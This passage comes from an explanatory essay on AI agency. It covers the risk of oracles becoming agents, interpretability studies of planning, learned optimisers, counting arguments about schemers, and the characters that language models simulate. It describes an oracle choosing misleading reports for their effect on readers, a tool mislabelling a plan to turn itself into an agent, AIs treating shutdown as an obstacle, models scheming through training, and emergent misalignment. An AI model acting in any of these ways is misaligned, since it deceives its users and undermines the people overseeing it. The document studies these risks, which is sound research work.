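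Karnofsky answered in the comments that ordinary software had repeatedly dealt with such problems. Google Maps doesn't represent roads as a person would, yet anyone can read its display. Yudkowsky pointed to the program that won Netflix's contest for predicting film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, which made its individual predictions hard to explain. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good ways of seeing why it made a particular prediction.

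Yudkowsky's reply gives good reasons to doubt that "just make suggestions" is a simple or safe specification, but it doesn't show that an oracle would pursue goals. He was mainly arguing that building an oracle would take the same kind of expertise as building an agent. One of the unexplained parts he pointed to is now less of an obstacle, because language models can usually work out what a person means by an ordinary request without anybody writing a scoring function for "hospital". But this ability comes from training, so developers can't inspect it as they could a line of code.

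### Three places for a goal in a hospital plan

The council's oracle could contain goals in its answer, in the computation that finds the answer, or in how it chooses what to display.

If a council asks an AI how to open a hospital, the answer is a text that lists things to obtain. A $100 million loan at 5% over 30 years costs about $6.5 million a year, so lenders will want proof of income. Contracts with health insurers would provide that proof, but insurers want to see a licence, and the licence requires a site. Safety researchers worry about AI systems pursuing instrumental goals like money, permission and allies. Here they are the council's goals, though, and a printed guide to hospital finance would list them too.

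The computation may use subgoals that never appear in the answer. To close the gap, the system might look for a way to raise $60 million without borrowing. It might consider a public appeal, then a sale of town land, then a lease under which a university pays $60 million in advance for the right to run the hospital. The subgoal determines which ideas the system tries next and disappears when the search ends. A route planner also uses a temporary subgoal when it works out how to reach a bridge along the way. As long as the system can't phone the university while it is searching, the subgoal affects nothing in the town.

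Choosing what to display is different, because the display is the system's one action. Suppose the system can produce three reports, with these estimates:

| What the council reads | Chance that it adopts the plan | Chance that the plan works if adopted | Chance that the hospital gets built |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lease, with all terms stated | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| Smaller hospital, built in stages | 60% | 55% | 33% |
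| Lease, with the worst terms left out | 80% | 65% | 52% |

Leaving out the lease's worst terms makes the plan slightly less likely to work, because opponents may sue when they discover them. A system that ranks plans by how well they would work if adopted shows the lease with all its terms. A system that ranks its possible reports by the chance that the hospital gets built shows the misleading version, without the worst terms. Both systems know the same things and have searched the same plans, but the second system's score also includes the chance that the plan is adopted.

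The system that displays the misleading report chooses its answer for its effect on readers. If it learned that the councillors distrusted short reports, it would write a longer one, while the other system would still display the lease with all its terms. Choosing answers this way need not involve deceit, since a clear summary also makes people more likely to understand and adopt a plan. But it gives the system a reason to deceive whenever deceit works better.

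If the council adopts whatever it reads, the chance of adoption is 100% in every row, so the two rankings agree. A system that only ranks plans would then steer the town as effectively as an agent would, just as the shop's chatbot chose the subgoals for a manager who followed all its advice.

### The tool as its owner's best resource

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Tools want to become agents* that the best plan a tool could give for almost any goal would include turning the tool into an agent. If an owner asks a tool for the best plan within the owner's money, energy and influence, the tool is itself one of the resources the plan can use. If it is smart enough, it may be the most useful one. The best plan would then be to turn it into an agent with the owner's goal, and the smarter the tool, the better that plan becomes. The plan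 could also do this indirectly, for example by arranging for people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice.

For the hospital, this might mean giving the system control of the accounts and letting it negotiate with contractors. That plan will score highest only if the system is better at the work than the people and firms the town could hire, which will be true more often as systems become more capable. The system's search also has to include plans in which it acts, whereas a route planner that represents only roads can't propose driving the car. Finally, the score has to leave out what the council would lose by handing over control, as it does by default when the question mentions only the hospital.

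One commenter on Armstrong's post drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that agents are harder to predict than tools, even for another AI, so a planner might prefer to build more tools and make sure they obeyed. That seems reasonable for a project in which one bad contract could cost millions, but less so when mistakes do little harm and speed matters.

Another commenter objected that a system able to plan its own conversion into an agent is already an agent by definition. A reply said the system might only be ranking plans by quality, with "use this piece of software as an agent" first. By the definition used here, the reply is right. A programmer's manual can contain instructions for turning a program into an agent without being an agent itself. But a tool that finds this plan for itself must be able to represent itself and predict what would happen if it acted. In the hospital example,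 a system with those abilities would need only one more factor in its score to start choosing its answers for their effect.

Another objection was that a tool would have no reason to hide such a plan. Asked for the most efficient cure for cancer, it might well recommend that its owner remove its restrictions, but it would do so openly. A defender of Armstrong's argument replied by comparing two versions of a plan that gives the AI resources and makes it an agent. One is labelled honestly, and the other is called "How to give everyone a hug and a pony". If people carried out the honest version, somebody would notice and stop it, but nobody would object to the other until it was too late. The tool would therefore propose the mislabelled version because it is more likely to succeed.

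This example is more troubling than the misleading hospital report because the tool doesn't score plans on whether people will adopt them. It assumes that people will carry out each plan, but the label still affects the score because they react to it along the way. A designer could prevent this by having the tool search only over actions and having a separate program describe the highest-scoring plan as accurately as possible. That program would be Yudkowsky's explainer and would have the difficulties he described.

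Several commenters proposed limiting the request instead. They argued that an agent is useful for open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, so owners should ask for something finite and tell the system to stop. Someone replied that a tool can suggest one plan and stop, and the plan can still be to make the tool an agent. Another commenter said he already gave a limited goal every time he used Google Maps. But Google's engineers had narrowed that search by hand to routes a car can drive, and nobody has done the same for "build a hospital". A system that understands language could supply many of the missing limits, as a human adviser would. Neither side settled how reliably it would do so when searching hard for the best plan.

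### Long tasks and "wanting"

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute extended the argument from finding plans to completing them in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He counted a system as wanting an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever happens inside it. In an example he adapted from Yudkowsky, nobody thinks a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to talk that way if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

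Long tasks bring unexpected obstacles, and a system that switched targets at each one would rarely finish. Soares therefore thought it almost a tautology that a system good at long tasks would show this kind of wanting. He added, with less argument, that the target need not be the one its developers trained it on. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, but those people came to want good meals and admiring friends, and they later invented birth control. If an AI similarly ended up with the wrong target, people trying to shut it down would be another obstacle to reaching that target.

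Soares's argument applies more strongly to building the hospital than to answering the council's question. If construction involves 20 uncertain events with three possible outcomes each, a complete advance plan would need about 3.5 billion branches. Defenders of Soares made the same point about chess, where no program can write down its moves before the game starts. The council would have to return with news and ask again, and the system and council together would then show the persistence that Soares described. One commenter accepted the argument for planning tasks of this kind but doubted that it held for design tasks. An architect can finish drawings for a hospital without having to respond to events at the building site.

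Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, gave the main reply. He argued that a system good at answering "Which action would maximise X?" may answer the same question about Y just as well, in which case it is skilled at working out consequences but not attached to X. He noted that language models given a goal already suggested ways around obstacles, which is one sense of "wanting" something. But if the operator can change the goal by changing the prompt, the system doesn't "want" it in the sense required by arguments about AI danger, which assume that people can't control or test what the system wants. He thought Soares's case was persuasive mostly because it switched between these two meanings.

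Others answered that a want is still a want when people can see and redirect it, and that whether future systems will keep their wants visible is a separate question, especially after heavy reinforcement learning. Another commenter described a possible middle case, in which a person rates an AI's work every hour during a six-month project. Training would favour steps that look good to the rater, so the project could reach a long-term goal without the model aiming at it.

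Soares defined wanting so broadly that his main claim is hard to deny, but the claim also implies less than it seems to. Christiano's reply is limited too, because an operator who controls an agent's goal may not control its subgoals. This happened with the agent that tried to delete protected files.

*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* gives preliminary data from simple tests of qualities such as persistence and adaptability, built for the study. It compares models' results on these tests with their scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. One adaptability test had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. This supports a link between overcoming obstacles and success at longer tasks. But better models tend to be better at most things, and the correlations don't show whether a model has a target of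 its own.

A later review of Soares's post listed three ways his argument could be true without leading to disaster. An AI might also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to put integrity first when it conflicts with its other goals. Its drive to finish a task might not extend to betraying people. Or developers could choose not to build systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

### Planning inside language models

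Researchers can now check whether a language model plans before it writes. In the best-known test, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "starving rabbit". Anthropic researchers first guessed that the model wrote word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a second network, called a transcoder, to break a language model's internal activity into 30 million features, each of which tends to respond to one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line of a rhyming poem. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that suppressing the feature for the rhyme itself produced "jaguar".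 Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the phrase leading up to the ending, so the planned word shaped the words before it. In a sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated the features for a word they chose, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Their transcoder may have missed some planned words, or the model may not always plan. They tested where the planning happens on just one poem, and found an effect only at the line break. The model and the transcoder are private, so outsiders can't repeat the whole experiment.

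Finding a future word in a model's internal activity doesn't prove that the model is planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A researcher could predict its later outputs from its internal activity, even though counting doesn't require planning. They therefore count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a future word causes it both to produce that word and to write a context that leads to it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) similarly requires the representation to influence the words leading up to the future word.

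The simplest test asks a model to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an", the model has to have "accountant" ready in advance. Among five models from the Qwen-3 family, those with up to 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a", the middle-sized ones improved with size, and only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" reliably. On a related test, smaller models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

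Hanna and Ameisen then switched off the features for the planned word, and the models that had succeeded got worse at choosing "an". Making the same features five times stronger improved the models that had failed. Rhyming couplets were harder. Given 985 opening lines, the larger models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme early, but they seldom planned far ahead. The study wasn't a fully independent check on the Claude result, since Ameisen works at Anthropic and Hanna did the research in its fellowship programme.

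Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared open models from three families at more than ten sizes. In all three families, a simple classifier could identify the upcoming rhyme from the model's internal activity at the line break, and more easily in larger models. To test whether the models used this information, the researchers copied internal activity from one run into another and checked whether the rhyme changed. Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. The others kept using the rhyme word in the first line, so the information at the line break had almost no effect on what they wrote.

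Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the line-break result on four small open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Steering at the line break had a strong effect, but only on the next word. The injected word opened the new line in 703 of 720 samples but did not change the rhyme. He then replaced all of a model's activity at the line break with activity from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

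Jacopin doesn't treat this as a refutation. He searched for features that push the model toward writing a particular word, so he could have missed features that hold a plan, and his models were far smaller than Claude. Replacing all the activity avoids the risk of missing features, but not the limitation of model size. However, *What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on rhymes and on questions with known answers. The studies use different tests, which may explain some of the disagreement about small models.

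The planned rhyme is a subgoal inside a computation, like the oracle's search for $60 million that isn't debt. The planning extends over at most one line of verse, and none of the experiments tested whether a model picks its words for their effect on a reader. A language model answering the council would probably do most of its planning in written reasoning, which people can read. Hanna and Ameisen study unwritten planning partly because a model that could do it over longer distances might scheme without alerting anyone who monitors its text.

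## Can training on prediction produce an optimiser inside the model?

A rhyme that a model chooses at the start of a line is a subgoal that lasts for a few words. Training might also produce a model that runs its own search toward an objective nobody chose. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) make the case for expecting this in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*.

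### Two searches, two objectives

Training is a search through possible settings of a model's weights for ones that do better on an objective, such as predicting the next word with low error. On many tasks, this produces a model that relies on well-tuned habits. On some tasks, though, the best way to find a good answer is to search for it each time, so training may produce a model that itself searches.

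Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching. A learned optimiser is a trained model that fits the definition. (Their word is "mesa-optimiser", from the Greek for "below".) It has an objective of its own alongside the training objective, and the two are linked only through behaviour:

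θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_training(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_model(π | θ)]

Training keeps the weights whose policy scores best on the training objective, while the model follows the policy that best serves its own objective. Two models with different objectives therefore get the same score if they behave the same way in training.

Suppose developers reward a model for reaching the exit in 10,000 mazes, and a green sign hangs over every exit. A model that searches for a route to the exit and a model that searches for a route to the green sign would take the same paths, and both would score 100%. If someone then moves the sign to a cupboard, the first model still reaches the exit, but the second takes the shortest route to the cupboard. The second model can still navigate the maze, unlike a model that had only memorised turns, which would run into a wall.

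Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran to the end anyway. The experiment shows a mismatch between what developers rewarded and what the agent learned, although the agent may have learned only a habit of running right, without any internal search.

Varied training helps, because a few mazes with a misplaced sign would give the two models different scores, but it isn't always enough. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, with a reward for the light. A model whose goal is to press the button and one whose goal is to light the lamp would both press as often as they can. Training grades only behaviour, so it gives both models the same score, even though the delay before the reward shows that the reward comes from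 the lamp.

A substitute objective can even have the advantage of saving computation. Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an example. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of having children twenty years later. Disliking pain leads a child to avoid stubbing its toe without that calculation.

### When does training favour search?

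Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of when a learned search pays. Training has a budget of P units of optimisation, where each unit halves the remaining options. The model will face N situations that each need a different policy. Building a model that can do x units of search for itself costs f(x) units of the budget, and training spreads the rest over the N situations. Each situation then receives

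(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose training can supply 1,000 units of tuning, and building one unit of search into the model uses up 10 of them. With five situations, a model with no search gets 200 units of tuning for each, while a model built entirely around search has 100 units of search in each. With 100 situations, the first model gets only 10 units of tuning for each, while the second still has 100 units of search. In this example, search provides more than tuning when there are more than ten situations.

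They admit that their model makes questionable simplifications, but they identify other conditions that also favour search. Pressure toward compact models is one, since a general method for solving mazes takes less space than a list of every turn in one very long maze. Large models and models that can store intermediate results have more capacity for search. Tasks involving people may favour it too, because predicting what a planner will write may require some of the mechanisms used in planning, even if the goals belong to a character in the text.

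Other conditions make a learned optimiser less likely. A limit on computing time favours rules of thumb over search, and so does a search that programmers supply from outside, like AlphaGo Zero's. Noughts and crosses has simple rules for perfect play, so a model gains nothing by searching. Training also changes the model in small steps, so it may never produce a complete search algorithm if a partial one doesn't improve the score.

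A language model's first phase of training meets several of the favourable conditions, because the text is very varied, people wrote most of it, and the models are large. But a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before producing each token. Hubinger and colleagues drew most of their examples from reinforcement learning and thought that no system in 2019 contained a dangerous learned optimiser.

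### Networks trained to predict sequences

The best-known candidate for a learned optimiser in a pure predictor comes from a 2023 study by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues. They trained small transformers on sets of examples that followed a hidden linear rule, with a new rule in each input. The weights stayed fixed after training, so the network had to find each rule from the input alone.

Suppose the input gives the pairs 1→2, 2→4 and 3→6 and asks for the partner of 4. Ordinary gradient descent would start with a multiplier w of zero and repeatedly adjust it to reduce the squared error on the examples. With a step size of 0.05, the first step gives w = 0.05 × (1×2 + 2×4 + 3×6) = 1.4, so the prediction for 4 is 5.6. The next two steps give predictions of 7.28 and 7.78, approaching the right answer, 8.

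A transformer can make the same calculation through attention, which weights each item in the input by how well it matches the current one and adds up the results. Here, attention multiplies the question by each example's input to get a weight, multiplies that example's output by the weight, and adds the results. Scaled by 0.05, the sum is 0.05 × (4×1×2 + 4×2×4 + 4×3×6), which is again 5.6. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that a simplified attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent, and that their trained networks closely matched gradient descent. In a second paper, they reported a similar mechanism in transformers trained to predict the next element of a sequence, and called it mesa-optimisation.

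Researchers have disputed whether transformers learn from examples in a prompt by running gradient descent internally. Deqing Fu and colleagues found that transformers trained on linear problems improve from layer to layer much faster than gradient descent would, and more like Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the error. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues doubted that real language models run gradient descent this way, because changing the order of the examples changes a language model's answers, whereas a gradient step that sums over all the examples is the same in any order.

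The work also used networks that researchers had trained for the purpose, on tasks that one simple algorithm can solve, as Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) note in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Even if the gradient-descent reading is right, these networks optimise only the fit to a few examples in the input. The multiplier disappears with the input, and nothing in the calculation concerns what anyone does with the answer.

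Predictors can also learn some of what a search would need. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a small transformer that researchers trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, without ever showing it a board. They could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity, and when they edited those internal positions, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. The network had learned a model of the game but showed no sign of a preference about how the game goes.

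### A chess network trained to copy a search

Jenner and colleagues looked for search in a much more capable network, the one inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. They removed the engine's tree search, which works much like AlphaGo Zero's, and studied the network alone, which chooses a move in a single pass. Its developers had trained it on the results of searches by an earlier version, so it predicts which moves a search would favour.

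The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version didn't. In one, White gives up a knight on square g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

They ran the network on the puzzle and on a copy of the puzzle with one piece changed, then replaced the network's activity for a single square in the first run with that square's activity from the second. Doing this in a middle layer for the square of the player's second move (h4 in the example) lowered the odds of the correct move by an amount equivalent to its probability falling from 50% to 13%. Doing the same for the most influential of 61 other squares was equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%. A simple classifier could also identify the player's second move from the network's activity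 with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy of the network.

Jenner and colleagues chose positions where look-ahead was likely to matter, and they did not test whether the network compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this on 609 puzzles that had an alternative line. Disturbing the squares that mattered to one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found a weak signal of look-ahead as far as the player's fourth move, and the mechanism varied greatly with the type of position.

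Finding a search inside a network isn't enough to predict what the network will do. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines which move the same chess network would choose at each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer chose the winning move but the final output was a different move. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The look-ahead was working normally, and the network's estimate of who would win favoured the correct move in 97% of cases.

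Sandmann and colleagues traced much of the problem to late layers that favour safe play. Most of the lost solutions involved sacrificing a piece, which is usually a bad idea in ordinary games. When the researchers shifted the network's activity so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had lost. The search that generates the training data would have put 93% of its weight on the right move, so the training objective didn't cause the problem. A network can thus contain a working search whose results are overridden by other learned habits, so it is risky to assume that the network as a whole has the same aim as the search.

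### Networks trained by reward

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned from reward, over 250 million moves, to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The network had no built-in simulator of the rules or search procedure.

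Bush and colleagues counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its moves. For each square of the 8×8 board, they trained a small classifier to read from the network which way it would next push a box off that square, if at all. Together, these predictions traced paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and in one example the network replaced a shorter but blocked route with a longer one. The researchers could steer the network's moves by altering these internal plans. The network began to benefit from extra computation before moving at the same stage of training as the plans appeared.

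Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of how a Sokoban-playing network plans its moves. The network stores future moves in particular parts of its memory, and its weights encode how each move changes a position. An obstacle produces a negative value that spreads back along the planned path and erases the last few steps, so that another path can replace it.

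Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce search, however. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examines a language model trained with reinforcement learning on tic-tac-toe. The model wrote out explicit plans but often described the board wrongly. In one case it counted two Os and one empty square when there were one O and six empty squares, yet it still chose the best move. The paper interprets this as evidence that the model was using patterns in the prompt and not searching from the true position. This fits the expectation that training is unlikely to produce search in games where simple rules are enough to play well. In four-in-a-row, a larger game, language models do write out some search, but *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) finds it shallower than people's.

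### What would a predictor with its own objective do?

These experiments show that training can build search into a network, including a network trained only to predict. The search's target was always within the current input: a rule behind some examples, a win in one position, or a solved level. None of the experiments found a predictor with a lasting objective about the world beyond that input.

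The newspaper that forecasts petrol shortages shows what such an optimiser might look like. Imagine two learned optimisers that fit its old, unpublished records equally well. One searches for the forecast that will come true, and the other for the forecast that will have the lowest error, taking into account its influence on readers. Both output 0.2, the rate of shortages in those records, throughout training, because no forecast has influenced anybody yet. Then the newspaper starts publishing its forecasts, and both models receive this information in their input. The first now outputs 0.4, the forecast that will come true, and the second outputs 0, which will have a lower error.

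Both models can score perfectly on past records, so those scores don't distinguish them. There is still a reason to expect the first. The second needs extra machinery to predict its own influence, and that machinery doesn't improve its training score, so any pressure toward compact models works against it. An objective of the second kind is therefore less likely but still possible, because the machinery might come with something that does improve the score, such as a general ability to predict how people react to news.

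To look for such an objective, researchers could ask a predictor questions where the true answer differs from the influential one, then check whether its errors lean toward the same outcome across unrelated inputs, as random errors would not. They could then use the chess and Sokoban methods to help determine whether a search inside the network was producing the pattern.

### The counting argument

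There is little direct evidence, so much of the debate has been about a counting argument. In an early version, Hubinger and colleagues argued that if many objectives lead to the same behaviour in training, many more of them will be wrong than right, so most learned optimisers that score well should have a wrong one.

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* applied the idea to schemers, which are models that behave well in training so that they can pursue other goals later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer, whereas a model that behaves well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. In the strict version of the argument, schemers outnumber the other models that behave well in training, so training will probably produce one. Carlsmith put more trust in a "hazy" version, in which there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial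 weight. He conceded that this version was "not especially principled".

Belrose and Pope (2024) replied with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They considered a network trained to add four-digit numbers on 992 examples. There are 100 million possible sums, and a function that gets those 992 right could give any answer to the others. More than 10 to the power of 430 million functions fit the examples, and almost all of them fail on new sums. By the logic of the strict argument, training should produce a network that only memorises its examples, but real networks trained on this task generalise.

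Networks can represent many functions that fit the training data but fail on new data, and ordinary training does not find them. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do well on the training data and badly elsewhere. These networks had nearly perfect training accuracy but were right on new data less than 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Their weights were close to those of a network found by ordinary training, which scored 98.5% on new data.

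Belrose and Pope argue that the mistake is to assume every possibility is equally likely. A falling die can have any orientation, yet it almost never comes to rest on a corner. They also reject the idea that a model contains a slot for a goal, which training could fill with anything. In their view, a goal is a summary of how a system behaves.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* describes a hospital planner that generates many plans for an operation and keeps the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough candidates, it might choose a plan in which the staff clean the operating theatre endlessly and the patient never has surgery. This plan would exploit the classifier's blind spots, though nothing in the system is scheming to prevent lawsuits. The lost chess solutions support the general point that a system's internal objective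 may not describe its behaviour.

The parody refutes the strict argument but does less to answer the worry about the exit sign. For addition, the compact rule that fits the examples is also the one people want, and new sums expose any other rule. In the maze, "go to the exit" and "go to the sign" are both compact rules, and both work in every new maze with the sign in its usual place. The record of networks generalising well therefore gives no reason to expect one rule over the other.

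Some critics of the essay agreed with much of it, including the point that the strict version depends on the implausible assumption that all goals are equally likely. Another reader objected to the comparison with memorising, because overfitting was once a serious problem and researchers spent years developing methods that avoid it. Its absence today therefore doesn't show that expecting it was unreasonable. This is a fair objection to the hope that training will produce the right goals by default, but it doesn't include an estimate of how often the wrong ones would appear.

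The later post *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general argument that if there are many more Xs than Ys, we will probably get an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. The conclusion therefore depends on whether such a reason exists. Counting can also support the opposite conclusion. Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous predictors are rare at every level of training loss. They count predictors whose errors would have to line up to cause harm, while Carlsmith counts goals that would lead to good behaviour in training. Both arguments also need an account of which models training tends to find.

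The counting argument shows that a high training score can't establish which objective a model has, but it doesn't show how likely each possible objective is. The agent that ran past the coin isn't an example of the problem in a network trained only on fixed records, because that agent learned from reward.

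## Are the characters that a language model plays agents?

A learned optimiser would get its goal by an accident of training. A language model can also take on goals because much of the text it learns to predict is by or about people with goals, such as an advertiser who wants to sell something or a thriller villain who wants to steal diamonds. To predict how such a text continues, the model has to output what someone with that goal would write or do next. A simulated character is the speaker or author whose behaviour the model reproduces in this way.

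### One letter, two writers

Suppose a letter begins, "Dear Mrs Hale, I am writing about the $4,000 in your late husband's account." Say that bookkeepers wrote 90% of the letters in the training text that open this way, and swindlers wrote the rest. The swindlers go on to ask for a card number in 60% of their letters, and the bookkeepers in 1% of theirs. A model that has learned these proportions gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6, or about 7%, that the letter will ask for a card number.

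Suppose the letter's second sentence is "Please don't mention this to the bank." If 30% of the swindlers write that and only 0.1% of the bookkeepers do, the chance that the writer is a swindler rises from 10% to 97%, and the chance of a request for the card number rises to 58%. If the second sentence is instead "I enclose a copy of the ledger for your solicitor", which 20% of the bookkeepers and 0.5% of the swindlers write, the chance of the request falls to about 1%. The model's weights are the same in both cases, but it continues the first letter as a swindler and the second as a bookkeeper.

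*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a language model infers some of the beliefs and aims of whoever probably wrote a text, and that these inferences shape what it outputs. Training may not require this, since it rewards only accurate probabilities, which a model might produce without representing a writer.

Andreas first showed this on a small scale, with 10,000 invented encyclopedia articles, each a list of ten statements by a single author. Some authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and some believed both sets, even though they contradicted each other. Andreas trained a small network on the articles without telling it who had written which. A simple classifier could then identify the type of author from the network's activity partway through an article, with 98% accuracy. When he started the network in the average state for the first type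 of author, 89% of its output matched that type's beliefs.

The evidence from larger models is rougher. Andreas cites a test of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. Models answered truthfully about 38% of the time with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and under 20% when it contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained information about the questions, so some of the wrong answers came from the character rather than a lack of knowledge, although even the professor got 42% wrong.

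### Simulators and role play

In September 2022 a writer using the name janus published the essay *Simulators*. Safety researchers had spent years comparing agents, "genies" that carry out one order at a time, and oracles that answer questions. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, janus argued that language models were none of these. Janus compared a model to the laws of physics, which govern both a hunting fox and a falling rock but don't have the goal of feeding the fox. A model can produce a character with almost any goal and can just as easily produce that character's defeat. For example, if Mrs Hale's letter turns out to be a page from a detective novel, the likely continuation includes an arrest.

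In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) develop the idea for chat systems. They compare a model to an improviser who has not settled on a part. In their example, a player asks a chat system to think of an object and then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. A person would pick the object at the start. The model only outputs answers that fit the earlier ones, and when the player gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the player regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object. Shanahan and colleagues think characters work the same way: many are possible at the start of a conversation, and fewer as it goes on. They conclude that the model has no goals of its own, "not even simulated versions", though a character can seem to have them.

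If Mrs Hale replies that she will ask her son first, a model playing the swindler will probably output a reason not to wait, perhaps that the offer ends tonight. If she writes that her son is a police officer, the next letter will change again. The letters change depending on their effect on her, so the character passes the adaptation test for as long as the conversation lasts. However, it pursues the money only as well as the model predicts a swindler would, so a model trained purely on prediction should make him give up at about the point where real swindlers do.

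Shanahan and colleagues also suggest how to tell a deceptive character from a model that is making things up. Invented answers vary widely when the model generates them again. A model playing a dishonest car dealer would answer more consistently, but would have to tell different lies to different people. It would lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows its mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows its age, so an evaluator can detect the deception by playing both buyers.

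### How one character becomes the standard one

In a chat system, software puts the user's question into a script of a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the model continues the Assistant's part. In an early version, developers did little more than place fourteen sample conversations before the question. Later training adjusts the weights to make helpful and accurate replies more likely.

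In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that this later training mostly chooses and refines a character the model could already play. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer to that request. For example, developers may want to keep a system's instructions private. If they train it to reply that it has no instructions, the character giving that reply is most likely a liar, so the Assistant should become more willing to lie elsewhere. Training it to reply that it can't share them avoids this problem.

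Several findings fit this account. Christina Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. It already exists before later training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Emotional conversations can push a model along this direction, away from the Assistant. Another team found that under 1% of the internal features they examined were new after later training. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, concede that features carried over from the first phase of training may be easier to interpret, which would bias the evidence in their favour.

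They also report a result that is hard to reconcile with the view that the finished model is still only a predictor. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user offers two tasks and flips a coin to choose between them. One was a dice problem, which the model tends to prefer, and the other was a harmful request, which it tends to avoid. The text stopped during the user's turn, just before the outcome of the flip. 88% of the time, the model continued with the outcome that selected the dice problem, and 1% of the time with the other outcome. This bias appeared across 50 versions of the test. Before its later training, the model usually put the odds near 50%.

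A fair coin flip doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so a good predictor should give heads and tails equal probability. But the Assistant's preferences affected the model's prediction of a flip outside the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues think the character's traits may carry over into other text, but they can't rule out that the model itself has acquired the preferences.

### Narrow training, broad changes

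In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models (trained them further on a small dataset) to answer simple programming requests with insecure code. In conversations unrelated to programming, the models then produced statements about wanting to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and usually measure it by having another model grade answers to open questions. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), for example, fine-tuned a model on subtly risky financial advice, drew up to 1,000 answers to each of 56 questions, and counted an answer as misaligned if GPT-4o scored it below 30.

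Marks and colleagues explain the effect by what the code implies about the character who wrote it. Somebody who plants security holes without being asked is probably malicious or careless, so training on such code makes a malicious Assistant more likely. The best support is a control in which the user explicitly asks for insecure code. A model trained on the same code with those requests does not become broadly misaligned, because a helpful character would also write insecure code when asked.

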